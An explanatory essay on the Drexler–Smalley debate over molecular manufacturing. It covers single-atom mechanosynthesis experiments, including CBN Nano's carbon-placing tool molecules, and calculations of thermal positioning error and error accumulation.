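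Smalley then argued that a tool needs a fairly large group of atoms arranged around the reactants to steer a reaction, which makes it "something very much like an enzyme". He said that enzymes work only in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water. By his reasoning, biology therefore can't produce silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, and an assembler with the same limits couldn't build a radio or a laser. If Drexler wanted to avoid water, Smalley wrote, he would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

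Smalley had taken a similar position in the 1997 interview, when he said that a robot's finger couldn't build with atoms by itself but that with a catalyst or enzyme on the end, "I think you can do it". The 2001 article would have been more accurate with this exception, which turns an argument against all assemblers into an argument about what the tip of the tool should be. The requirement for water made the exception very restrictive in 2003.

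But the requirement was wrong, even for natural enzymes. Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had reported in 1984 that enzymes can work in organic solvents, as the Foresight Institute pointed out. Their main example was pig lipase, a digestive enzyme, which stayed active in almost dry solvent at 100 °C. Some enzymes can even act on molecules in a vapour, with no liquid present. Klibanov later noted that water is often a hindrance, because it promotes unwanted side reactions and many useful compounds don't dissolve in it.

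Smalley also overstated which materials cannot be made in water. Industry routinely deposits pure copper from a water solution by passing a current through it. His claim is stronger for silicon, aluminium and titanium, which bind oxygen so tightly that the current splits the water before it deposits them.

Klibanov's work shows that controlled chemistry doesn't always need water, but it doesn't prove that dry enzymes could build a nanofactory. Pig lipase is a protein that folded in water before anyone dried it. It carries out ordinary organic reactions and doesn't provide a way to build diamond.

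### What Drexler offered instead

Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes and no living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together in what he called "machine-phase" chemistry, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on a solvent and random motion. If a reaction needs surroundings like those an enzyme or solvent provides, a designer can attach suitable chemical groups to the tool, next to the reactive part. He regarded damage and errors as problems for systems engineers, who could use spare parts and computer control.

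He also explained why positioning speeds up a reaction. Molecules in solution meet at random angles and drift apart, but a machine can hold two reactants in the best orientation while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second. Drexler expected each device to perform about a million operations a second, which leaves time for roughly a million attempts per operation.

This helps explain what he meant by "suitably chosen reactants". At room temperature, crossing an energy barrier of about 0.36 eV takes a million attempts on average. A reaction that has to succeed almost every time needs a lower barrier, or a mechanical push that lowers it. This favours very reactive groups such as radicals and carbenes, which are also the most likely to attack the wrong atom if they touch it. Drexler relied on the machinery to keep them away from everything except their targets.

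Drexler's account of how mechanosynthesis could work is coherent. Smalley unfairly dismissed it as a "pretend world" in which atoms go where a computer directs them, although Drexler had described a physical mechanism. But Drexler claimed more than he could support. He wrote that positional control would make steps as reliable as the switching in a computer, and that the supporting analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". Surviving scrutiny did not show that the method would work, and in 2003 nobody had built a diamond structure with a mechanical tool.

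Drexler's account of the factory's products had a similar weakness. He argued that chemists can already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, so adding positional control to their methods would let a factory arrange the same materials in complex, precise ways. But the existing methods don't necessarily work one bond at a time. To grow diamond from a gas, for example, manufacturers heat a surface to several hundred degrees and flood it with loose hydrogen atoms, which strip away much of the carbon that bonds in the wrong form. A nanofactory can't use that process without giving up control over its interior. It needs new reactions that form the right bonds the first time, and the calculations published by 2003 covered only a few candidates.

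Drexler did sketch a route, much like the one in his 1981 paper, in which simple machines that work in solution help build better ones. He agreed that this would require a large, coordinated engineering effort. Smalley was right that there was no working strategy, but he took this as a sign that Drexler implicitly accepted that the idea couldn't work. That is a poor inference, because people often know that something is possible before they know how to do it.

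### How readers judged the exchange

*Chemical & Engineering News* printed eight letters about the debate in January 2004. In the Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, Merkle counted five in favour of molecular manufacturing, one clearly against and two that seemed sceptical. Merkle had co-written the 2001 rebuttal, so he was hardly a neutral judge. Some of the letter writers weren't neutral either. Chris Phoenix, who contributed to *Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004), had designed a nanofactory the year before. Eight letters chosen by an editor can't show what chemists in general believed.

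One writer wondered whether molecular manufacturing would break the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in an isolated system tends to increase. In a letter that June, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler replied that this argument would count equally against crystals and living things. He was right, because a factory isn't isolated and can create order inside as long as it releases enough heat outside. Drexler also said he knew of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusion but none willing to endorse the claim about water.

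Supporters emphasized Smalley's remark that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, did so in a statement quoted in Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial*. The remark was a concession in his argument about fingers, but Smalley never conceded that a dry machine could do precise chemistry.

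The two men were also arguing about different machines. Smalley was attacking the self-replicating "nanobot", and he ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children". He feared that the public would stop supporting nanotechnology because of such stories. Drexler was defending an enclosed factory, and said that denying its feasibility was dangerous because it would leave the United States unprepared. When *The New York Times* reported that the debate was about whether anyone could build a nanobot, Drexler protested that the central issue was molecular manufacturing. His letter is reproduced in KurzweilAI's *Nanobots, Real or Imagined* (2003).

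The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, concluded in 2004 that the exchange between Drexler and Smalley had settled nothing and that the two seemed to be talking past each other. Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and an early version of the US nanotechnology act would have provided one. The final version, passed in late 2003, called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved.

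At the end of 2003, a fair reader could have rejected Smalley's claim of impossibility with some confidence, because his 2001 argument would also have ruled out ordinary chemistry and his 2003 argument relied on a false statement about enzymes. There was much less reason to believe that a factory could make almost anything. Such a factory would need a large set of reactions that work reliably in a vacuum, and the direct evidence for them was a few calculations and a handful of experiments near absolute zero. Smalley guessed that the set was very small and Drexler was confident that it was large, but neither had counted the reactions.

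## Can a tool place chosen atoms where it is told to?

When Drexler and Smalley exchanged their letters in 2003, physicists had been moving single atoms for 13 years. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope (STM) to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell out the company's name. They worked at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, because xenon hardly bonds to anything and would have drifted away at a higher temperature. The experiment positioned atoms very precisely but involved almost no chemistry.

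Strong bonds were harder to control. During the 1990s, researchers learned to knock single hydrogen atoms off passivated silicon with electrons from an STM tip. Engineers have since made single-atom transistors by letting in a gas that reacts only at the bare sites. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles. According to Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, researchers have therefore placed only a few elements with true atomic precision this way, including phosphorus and arsenic. Ho and Lee's 1999 experiment with carbon monoxide and iron also relied on voltage to pick up and release the molecule.

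In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues moved single atoms without using voltage. They used an atomic force microscope (AFM), which measures the force between tip and surface instead of a current. By pressing the tip gently against a silicon crystal, they removed one chosen atom, and they also put an atom back into a gap. In 2008, a group that included two of the team, Óscar Custance and Seizo Morita, wrote small patterns at room temperature by swapping atoms between the tip and the surface.

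So mechanical force alone can break and form strong bonds at a chosen place. The weakness of these experiments was the tip, which researchers often prepared by pushing it into a surface, leaving an unknown cluster of atoms at the end. A manufacturing system needs tools that behave the same way every time, and nobody can design a reaction for a tool whose structure is unknown.

### Moriarty's objections and Phoenix's replies

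Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to put a molecule of known structure at the end of the tip. The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* describes a tool that Freitas applied to patent. Its working end was a pair of carbon atoms on top of a small cage-shaped molecule. Chemists would make this molecule in bulk, attach it to a surface, and grow a diamond handle on it big enough for a microscope to hold. The tool would press the two carbon atoms against a diamond surface and leave them there.

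In 2004 Chris Phoenix asked Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, to set out the case against mechanosynthesis. Richard Jones published their 56-page correspondence on his blog, Soft Machines, and the argument continues in the comments under the post *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*

Moriarty first criticized the handle, which had to grow as an upside-down pyramid with the tool molecule at its point. Phoenix had said that experiments already demonstrated this kind of growth, but Moriarty pointed out that they had only shown diamond crystals growing from seed molecules, without the required shape. Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second method, which was to lower a broken AFM tip onto the molecule, let bonds form at random and pluck the molecule off. Freitas had already admitted that this gave poor control over the molecule's position and orientation, and even over how many molecules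 stuck to the tip. If the tool is off by the width of an atom, it will deliver its carbon to the wrong site.

Moriarty also thought that some of the proposed tools would get in each other's way. One reaction in *Nanosystems* uses two tools at once, approaching at right angles to each other towards targets a few tenths of a nanometre apart. Moriarty said that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would collide. Hal Finney, a commenter on the blog, objected that the drawing shows a mature factory's tools, so the shape of present-day tips can't prove it wrong. His objection is a fair reply to a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't help anyone make the first tool.

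Surface atoms with dangling bonds also tend to shift and pair up, which scientists call reconstruction, so a half-built structure may rearrange itself between steps. Phoenix had written that if one surface reconstructs, a designer should choose another. Moriarty answered that very few surfaces don't reconstruct. Unwanted reactions were also a problem, since the carbon-placing tool had succeeded only about 20% of the time in a simulation. Moriarty asked whether Phoenix was simply assuming that each step would be error-free.

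Phoenix's general answer was that if one reaction or material fails, engineers can try another. Jones and Moriarty both objected that every substitution rules out some materials, so a designer who makes enough of them may end up with a working machine that can build very little. This is a strong argument against a machine that makes almost anything and a weaker one against a machine that makes only diamond. Moriarty accepted this distinction. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he praised Drexler's "careful and clever choice" of material in *Nanosystems* but could not see why people extended the scheme to nearly every element.

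They also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Phoenix preferred a broad definition of mechanosynthesis. Moriarty wanted a narrow one, in which a molecule that the designer has chosen in advance carries out the reaction without help from an electric field. Moriarty wrote on Soft Machines in 2005 that, by this standard, nobody had demonstrated even the most basic tool, the ethynyl radical. It consists of two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond, with an unpaired electron at the end, and should pull a hydrogen atom off a surface. Using one tool to remove hydrogen and another to add carbon was harder still, because the microscope would have to change tools and find the same spot again. Phoenix mentioned a company that was developing an AFM with two tips, but its tips were about 10 nanometres in radius. Moriarty called a five-year timescale for a two-tool system "hopelessly optimistic".

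Moriarty nonetheless expected a limited number of steps to work on a well-chosen surface, such as hydrogen-covered diamond or hydrogen-covered silicon. Jones judged that serious problems would probably prevent anyone from carrying out Freitas's proposal in its original form. Phoenix later said that he might have conceded too easily.

Freitas and Merkle continued the theoretical work in *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), which proposed nine molecular tools made of carbon, germanium and hydrogen. The three main ones remove a hydrogen atom, add a hydrogen atom and place a pair of carbon atoms. Their quantum-chemistry calculations covered several hundred reaction steps, including steps to recharge the tools, and a similar number of possible side reactions. Jones published a critical article that year, and Freitas and Merkle responded in *Research challenges for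 the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), calling several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers".

Starting in 2008, Moriarty's group tried to test the idea on real diamond. After ten months they had only a few poorly resolved AFM images of the surface. Diamond is so hard that it easily ruins the atomic structure at the end of a tip, and to repair a damaged tip the researchers had to move it to a metal sample and back. After about a year they switched to silicon and did much better, because silicon is easier to clean and a tip can usually be repaired on the silicon itself.

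### A sharp molecule and a blunt probe

The next experiments came from CBN Nano Technologies, a company based in Ottawa. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Canadian Bank Note Company, a security printer, bought the firm in 2017, when it was called Nanofactory Corporation. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its three main experimental papers, and the Canadian government has paid part of the cost.

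CBN published little at first. Damian Allis, one of its scientists, writes in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* that academic papers on diamond mechanosynthesis stopped in 2011 and that patent applications took their place. In 2025 the company described a simple tool molecule, a germanium atom with four short arms. Three arms serve as legs that bond to a silicon surface, and the fourth points upwards, ready to react. Allis says such a molecule needs, among other things, flexible legs that match the spacing of the silicon atoms, a rigid body and an accessible reactive end.

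The main experiments use a larger molecule and a method called inverted-mode STM. An ordinary STM has a sharp metal tip that scans a flat sample. CBN's scientists made the probe blunt and flat instead, and used molecules standing on the sample as the sharp tips. The procedure works like this:

1. The researchers etch a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and heat it to 1,200 °C. At this temperature, silicon atoms migrate along the surface and blunt the sharp point, leaving a rounded end with a flat, clean terrace of crystal on top, tens of nanometres across. For most of the experiments they then cover the terrace with hydrogen. This is where they will build.
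2. They scatter tool molecules thinly over a separate flat piece of silicon. Each molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it. Three legs bond the cage to the silicon, and two carbon atoms with a protective iodine atom stick up from the germanium.
3. They scan the probe across the molecules. Each upright molecule is much sharper than the probe, so the microscope produces an image of the probe's terrace as "seen" from that molecule.
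4. They choose a molecule and raise the voltage to around four volts, which removes the iodine. This leaves the carbon pair with an unpaired electron, which makes it an ethynyl radical.
5. They line up the radical with the chosen site, set the voltage to zero, bring the two surfaces together by a fixed distance and pull them apart. If nothing has changed, they try again 0.05 nanometres closer.
6. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

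This deals with the unknown tip because chemists made the tool molecule and know its structure. The researchers can also check the tool's condition from its image, which differs depending on whether the tool still has its iodine, has lost it or has picked up hydrogen. As a test, Barrera and colleagues shone ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon–iodine bonds, on the molecules and saw the same change in the images as when they used voltage.

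The method also makes it easy to change tools. The researchers move the probe over another molecule, and because each molecule gives an image of the same terrace, they can find the same atoms again. Moriarty had expected this step to be difficult with ordinary tips.

The control is incomplete. Many molecules land in the wrong position, so the researchers use only those that give a clear image. Barrera and colleagues say they don't know what happens when some tools suddenly stop imaging properly. They also don't know why only some molecules give good images of a hydrogen-covered probe.

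### Removing hydrogen

Barrera and colleagues first used the radical to pull single hydrogen atoms off the silicon probe, at 4.4 K and less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure. Moving the hydrogen from silicon to carbon releases about 2 eV, but when the surfaces are too far apart, an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV prevents the move. In ordinary chemistry, heat gets atoms over such barriers, but the thermal energy at 4.4 K is only about 0.0004 eV. The machine instead pushes the surfaces together, which lowers the barrier until it disappears and the hydrogen transfers.

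This was the basic tool that nobody had demonstrated in 2005, and it worked at zero voltage, as Moriarty's definition required. The paper reports success in 27 of 28 trials, counting any trial in which the tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom, whether or not it was the right one. The supplementary data show that 20 of the 27 atoms came from the target site and seven from somewhere else. In the remaining trial the tool broke, and the next push stripped hydrogen from a large area of the probe.

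The researchers then tried to remove a second atom next to the first gap. All 24 attempts removed one hydrogen atom, and 21 of them (88%) removed the right one, compared with 71% of attempts for the first atom. The reaction was very reliable in this early test, but the aim was not. During later scanning, a gap sometimes moved to the neighbouring silicon atom, although the researchers could move it back.

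### Adding carbon

Cowie and colleagues showed at 4 K in May 2026 that the same molecule can also give up its carbon pair. Atoms on this silicon surface form rows with troughs between them. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms facing each other across a trough, which left two bare silicon atoms, and then pressed the radical into the space between them. They used voltage pulses to remove the hydrogen but no voltage to transfer the carbon.

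They built a small pattern in four steps, repeating each step many times:

| Step | Successes | Range for the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair across the trough | 184 of 197 (93%) | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 (97%) | 91–99% |
| Add a pair to one of them, making a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 (92%) | 81–97% |
| Add a pair to the other, making two chains | 27 of 32 (84%) | 68–93% |

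In a separate demonstration, the researchers placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, and the pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K. The tool also added a pair to one already on the silicon, forming a new carbon–carbon bond and a four-carbon chain on silicon that nobody had reported before. This result was more important for Drexler's proposal, because a tool that can only put carbon on bare silicon cannot build anything more than one layer high.

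Twenty-four of the 351 attempts failed. In nine of them, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of delivering carbon. This side reaction is expected, since the same radical is also used as a tool for removing hydrogen. The last step had the lowest yield and was the only one where the researchers saw the same unwanted carbon product more than once. Either the tool touched the finished chain next to its target, or the new chain bonded sideways to its neighbour. Crowding was therefore already causing errors with eight carbon atoms. These yields would be far too low for a structure that needs thousands of steps, unless a machine could find and fix its mistakes.

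Nobody can read the identity of a bond directly from an STM image, so Cowie and colleagues had to infer what they had made. The evidence for the carbon pair is good. The image matches a simulation, the symmetry rules out the other likely arrangements, and the company's scientists have produced the same feature by a different route, from acetylene gas. The four-carbon chain is a little less certain because the simulated image has a dark line that doesn't appear in the experimental one. The researchers attribute this difference to the microscope's limited resolution.

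### Why the carbon stays on the surface

As the tool pulls back, the carbon pair is stretched between the tool's germanium atom and a silicon atom on the probe. Three things could happen:

- The germanium–carbon bond breaks, and the carbon stays on the probe.
- The silicon–carbon bond breaks, and the tool keeps its carbon.
- The bonds that hold the silicon atom in the crystal break, and the tool pulls the silicon atom out.

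Cowie and colleagues calculated that breaking the carbon's bond to germanium takes 5.200 eV, while breaking its bond to silicon on the probe takes 5.139 eV. This small difference favours the carbon staying on the germanium, yet it moved to the probe in more than nine out of ten attempts.

The calculation used small stand-in molecules, so an error of 0.06 eV would not be surprising. Energy may also be the wrong thing to compare. When something pulls on a chain at 4 K, the link that can withstand the least force breaks. How much force a link can withstand depends on the direction of the pull and how each bond stretches, as well as the total energy needed to break it.

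The building site also helps the transfer. Once the germanium bond breaks, the carbon pair stands upright on one silicon atom, with an unpaired electron at its free end. It then tips over the trough and bonds to the second bare silicon atom. The transfer releases energy overall because the carbon pair has exchanged one bond to germanium for two bonds to silicon. The simulations suggest that if the tool presses in more deeply, the second silicon bond can form before the germanium bond breaks.

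The company's scientists showed that the site matters by trying the same tool on bare silicon, without any hydrogen. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, report that the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom, which happened in only about one attempt in 350 on the hydrogen-covered surface. Several silicon–silicon bonds hold such an atom in place, but each takes only about 2.2 to 2.6 eV to break, and they can break one at a time. Even when the tool did leave its carbon, the carbon pair could settle in any of three positions.

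Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon every time. Replacing its germanium atom with carbon raised the energy needed to break the tool's bond to the carbon pair from 5.213 to 5.488 eV. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and in all 100 attempts at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. These 163 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%, but the new tool is clearly more reliable than the first.

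Blue and colleagues attribute the result to changing a single atom. But they also shortened the molecule's legs, to reduce the number of ways it could attach to the surface, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The new atom is probably the main cause, because in theory a stronger bond at that point should stop the tool from losing its carbon. Either way, chemists changed the outcome of the reaction by changing the design of the tool, as Drexler had told Smalley they would be able to.

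The researchers used the new tool to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten silicon atoms in size at 77 K. In one case a silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface, and they removed it with another tool, which is a simple form of error correction. They also saw the kind of reconstruction that Moriarty had warned about. When they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms sometimes paired up in new positions on their own, once during a scan.

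### What remains of fat and sticky fingers

CBN's results count against both of Smalley's 2001 objections. Each tool is a single molecule that works without extra fingers, and it releases its carbon in most attempts. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary for people interested in cryonics, concludes that in these limited systems the two problems are "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". The evidence supports this. The redesigned tool even uses sticking to remove silicon.

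A version of the fat-fingers problem still limits the shapes a tool can build. In CBN's microscope, two nearly flat surfaces face each other, and a tool less than about a nanometre or two tall stands between them. The tool can reach the top of a flat workpiece, but it couldn't reach into a deep hole or work on a vertical side. Building the inside of a bearing would take either a slimmer, longer tool or a clever order of assembly.

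According to Allis's website, the 2026 results resolved "a feasibility debate" that had lasted for more than three decades. They do settle whether positional chemistry is possible, but they don't show that it can build complex machines. The longest carbon structure built so far is a chain of four atoms, while in diamond each carbon atom bonds to four others in a three-dimensional lattice. Nobody has used these tools to make any diamond or any moving part. CBN has demonstrated versions of two of the three main tools in Freitas and Merkle's set, the one that removes hydrogen and the one that places carbon pairs, both on silicon. Building diamond would also require the tool that adds hydrogen, and experimenters would have to solve the surface problems that stopped Moriarty's group.

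Each tool also works only once. After it has delivered its carbon or taken a hydrogen atom, the researchers move to a new one. The surface holds plenty of molecules for an experiment, but chemists have to make a custom molecule with dozens of atoms for every two carbon atoms they place. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools. Freitas and Merkle calculated reactions that might do this, but none of the three experiments involved reloading a tool.

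Temperature is another gap, because CBN's scientists placed carbon only at 4 K, while Drexler's factory would run warm, and its tools and workpiece would shake much more. The silicon results at 77 K are encouraging, and the atom-swapping experiment of 2008 shows that at least one mechanical reaction works at room temperature, but we can't infer from either how often a carbon-placing tool would hit the right site in a warm machine.

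All three experiments come from a single company that hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues declare they have filed patents, and they treat the underlying data as intellectual property, though academics can ask to see it. This is no reason to think the results are wrong, and the papers report failures openly. But another laboratory would need the tool molecules, the special probes and a suitable microscope to check the results.

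Work by other groups supports CBN's general approach but doesn't repeat its carbon placements. Cowie and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bothra, Stieg, Gimzewski and Sautet on transferring single gold atoms with a carbon radical on a surface. The U.S. Department of Energy describes a project with much the same layout as CBN's, in which a radical tool stays still while a microscope tip moves above it. The project aims to sharpen the tip by pulling off unwanted atoms one at a time.

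According to *Mechanosynthesis*, conference abstracts suggest that the company's next step is to place carbon pairs that carry hydrogen. Unlike a bare carbon pair, a pair with hydrogen at one end has two different ends, so the tool would have to control its orientation as well as its position.

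## Can errors be kept low enough to build something large?

The most reliable carbon-placing step in CBN's experiments worked 97% of the time, at 4 K. A useful machine part might need a million steps, and Drexler's factory would carry them out at room temperature or above. Its success would depend on how often a single step goes wrong and what the machinery can do about failures.

### How far heat moves a tool

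A tool on its mount behaves like a weight on a spring. If the spring has stiffness k_s, moving the tool a distance x from its resting position takes an energy of ½k_s x². By the equipartition theorem, a standard result in physics, heat gives the spring an average energy of ½k_B T at temperature T, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Therefore

½k_s × (average of x²) = ½k_B T

and the typical displacement, σ, is

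σ = √(k_B T / k_s)

The tool spends about 68% of its time within σ of its target in any one direction, and about 95% within 2σ.

A tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves 0.1 nanometres under a force of one billionth of a newton. At 300 K, about room temperature, its wobble σ is 0.020 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond (0.154 nanometres). At 4 K it is 0.0023 nanometres. Because σ varies with the square root of temperature divided by stiffness, cooling the tool 75-fold makes it only about nine times steadier, and halving the wobble takes four times the stiffness. According to Open Philanthropy, *Nanosystems* aims to position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, which is five times σ for this tool at room temperature.

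Quantum uncertainty adds a spread of its own, which remains even at absolute zero:

σ_q = √(ħ / (2√(k_s m)))

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and m is the mass of the moving part. Heavier parts have less quantum spread, but mass does not affect the thermal spread. On the same spring, a tool with the mass of 50 carbon atoms has a quantum spread of about 0.004 nanometres, a fifth of the thermal spread at room temperature. An arm with millions of atoms has much less quantum spread. AccessScience, an online encyclopedia, describes heat as overwhelmingly the more important effect for nanomechanical parts at room temperature. Freitas's rule of thumb is that the thermal formula is accurate to about 10% at body temperature if the spread is more than about 0.01 nanometres.

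Quantum spread can exceed thermal spread in the cold and for light atoms in stiff bonds. At 4 K, the quantum spread of the 50-atom tool is nearly twice its thermal spread, though both are tiny. At room temperature, a hydrogen atom bonded to carbon has a quantum spread of about 0.008 nanometres along the bond, compared with a thermal spread of 0.003. Hydrogen can also tunnel through an energy barrier that it doesn't have enough energy to go over. Cowie and colleagues list tunnelling as one possible reason their carbon-placing tool sometimes took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site.

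### Reaching the wrong atom

To react at a wrong site, the tool has to bend away from its target by some distance d, which costs ½k_s d². The chance of finding it there, relative to the chance of finding it on target, is the Boltzmann factor e^(−E/k_B T), where E is that energy. For the 10 N/m tool at 300 K:

- Bending 0.1 nanometres costs about 12 k_B T, and the odds are about one in 175,000.
- Bending 0.2 nanometres costs about 48 k_B T, and the odds are about one in 10^21.

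Doubling the displacement takes four times the energy, and the odds fall exponentially with that energy. This is why Drexler emphasized stiff materials so heavily, and why a modest gain in stiffness can matter more than a large gain in anything else.

The estimate assumes that the wrong reaction is no easier than the right one. An energy barrier 0.31 eV lower for the wrong reaction would cancel the whole advantage at 0.1 nanometres. A reactive tip may also be attracted to the wrong atom as it approaches, which would supply part of the energy needed for bending. Stiffness also gives no protection against a wrong reaction at the right site.

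This estimate also assumes perfect aim. If the arm's resting position is off by 0.05 nanometres, towards a wrong site 0.2 nanometres from the target, the tool must bend 0.15 nanometres to reach the wrong atom and 0.05 to reach the right one. The difference in energy is then only 24 k_B T, and the odds of a mistake rise from one in 10^21 to about one in 30 billion. That would still be excellent, but it is 30 billion times worse than with perfect aim, from an error of a third of a bond length.

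CBN's results suggest that these omissions matter more at present than heat does. At 4 K, bending a 10 N/m tool by 0.1 nanometres takes about 900 k_B T, so heat would never do it. The tool's stiffness would have to be around 0.006 N/m for heat to shake it that far. Yet nine of the 351 carbon placements ended with the tool taking hydrogen from a nearby site instead, an error that a calculation of thermal wobble alone would not have predicted. Besides tunnelling, Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool may flex sideways or that the microscope may not control its position well enough. Better engineering might fix either of these last two problems.

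### A steady tip on a shaky base

A tip that stays within 0.02 nanometres of its place on the mount can still miss its target, because the mount moves too. Richard Jones raised this problem in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a list of research questions that followed the Nottingham debate. Jones accepted Drexler's method of calculating thermal noise but pointed out that *Nanosystems* applies it to only one engineering design, the tip of a positioning arm. He argued that precision there is necessary but not obviously sufficient. The simulations of the time pinned parts of each machine to fixed points in space, but in a real machine, he wrote, the supports would be "just as wobbly" as the parts they carry.

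The effect is easy to calculate for a chain of parts, because springs joined end to end are softer than any one of them:

1/k_total = 1/k_1 + 1/k_2 + 1/k_3 + …

Suppose the tool, the arm, the base and the clamp on the workpiece each have a stiffness of 10 N/m. Their combined stiffness is 2.5 N/m, which doubles the wobble to 0.041 nanometres and raises the odds of a 0.2-nanometre miss from one in 10^21 to one in 175,000. A long arm also magnifies any tilt at its base. With a 100-nanometre arm, a tilt of a hundredth of a degree moves the tip by almost 0.02 nanometres.

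Sliding joints are a particular weakness because no bonds connect the two parts. Freitas puts the stiffness of nonbonded interactions at around 0.1 N/m, which would let heat move a part by 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a bond. A large contact area makes the joint stiffer. Phoenix, drawing on *Nanosystems*, gives a stiffness of more than 30 N/m for each square nanometre of contact between two surfaces that stick together without bonding. This helps explain why Drexler's arm is bulky. By Freitas and Merkle's count, it has 49 parts and about four million atoms, excluding its base and controls, and it is 30 nanometres thick.

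When Freitas and Merkle designed their own assembler, they considered the stiffness of everything in the mechanical loop from the tool tip to the workpiece. Even the outer shell has to be stiff, because the positioning device stands on it. In their formula, the stiffness of a flat wall grows with the cube of its thickness, so a wall twice as thick is eight times as stiff.

The general way to reduce errors is to enlarge the parts. Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, discussed this for Drexler's proposed mechanical computer, in which sliding rods do the work of transistors. Merkle wrote that the error rate quoted for the computer, one in 10^12, was simply a design objective, and that doubling the size of the parts would double their stiffness and cut the error rate dramatically. If the rods could still tolerate only the same displacement, the rate would fall to roughly one in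 10^24. Larger parts need more material and more energy to move them. Enlargement also doesn't work for the working end of a tool, which has to stay slim enough to reach the site.

This answers part of Jones's objection. The spring calculation works for any number of parts, so complexity alone doesn't make the wobble impossible to calculate, and a designer can reduce it by thickening the softest links. But the calculation gives only the position of a stationary tool. It doesn't show whether a train of gears will keep meshing in a running machine while the teeth, axles and supports all shake. Jones asked for simulations of fairly complex machines at realistic temperatures, with the mountings free to move. When a commenter on his blog pointed to new calculations of a carbon-placing tool at room temperature, Jones welcomed them but replied that they dealt with the tip and didn't examine the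 noise in complex mechanisms.

### How errors add up

If each step fails with probability e, and one failure doesn't affect the next, the chance that all N steps succeed is

(1 − e)^N

CBN's first carbon placement had a 93% yield. At that rate per step, only about 0.07% of 100-step builds, or one in 1,400, would come out intact. CBN's four-step pattern of eight carbon atoms would come out right only 70% of the time if the researchers had a single try at each step.

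| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1.4 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.07% | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | almost none | almost none |
| One in a billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 24% |
| One in 10^15 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column is for a solid diamond cube 200 nanometres wide, built at one step per atom. Each device in Phoenix's factory makes blocks of this size.

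The bottom row is close to what *Nanosystems* assumes. In the test case that Freitas and Merkle cite, the arm has to attach a molecule to one particular carbon of a double-bonded pair, whose atoms are about 0.134 nanometres apart. By Drexler's calculations, it might hit the wrong carbon only once in 10^15 attempts. By the simple estimate, achieving that error rate at room temperature takes a stiffness of about 16 N/m, which is reasonable for a thick diamond arm.

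But the figure covers only one kind of mistake, reaching for the wrong atom, and CBN's tools fail in other ways too. No experiment is close to testing the figure. Even 351 flawless attempts would show only that the error rate was probably below about 1%, whereas at the claimed rate a device working at a million steps a second would make this kind of error only once in 32 years. The claim therefore depends entirely on whether the calculation included every important way to fail.

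Even with one error in 10^15, large products would have flaws. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so about 50 billion would be in the wrong place. Anything that size has to work despite flaws, and AccessScience notes that larger systems would need either damage-tolerant parts or redundancy.

### Checking and repairing

The most direct remedy is to inspect each site after each step and fix any errors. If a machine with a 7% error rate found and corrected 99% of its mistakes, the remaining rate would be 0.07%, and about half of its 1,000-step builds would succeed. To reach 0.01%, it would have to correct 99.86% of its mistakes.

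Cells correct errors when they copy DNA. The copying enzyme inserts a wrong letter roughly once in every 100,000, but it cuts out most of its mistakes, and other enzymes fix most of the rest. The final error rate is around one in a billion letters or lower. So molecular machinery can correct errors very well. DNA makes this unusually easy, though, because the old strand shows what the new one should contain and a wrong letter fits badly.

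Cowie and colleagues have demonstrated inspection for a few atoms at a time, by taking a microscope image of the site after every approach. This is reliable but slow, and a factory working at a million steps a second couldn't stop to image each one. Repair is much less advanced. CBN's scientists have made a few one-off repairs, but they haven't shown a routine that finds and fixes faults as a structure grows.

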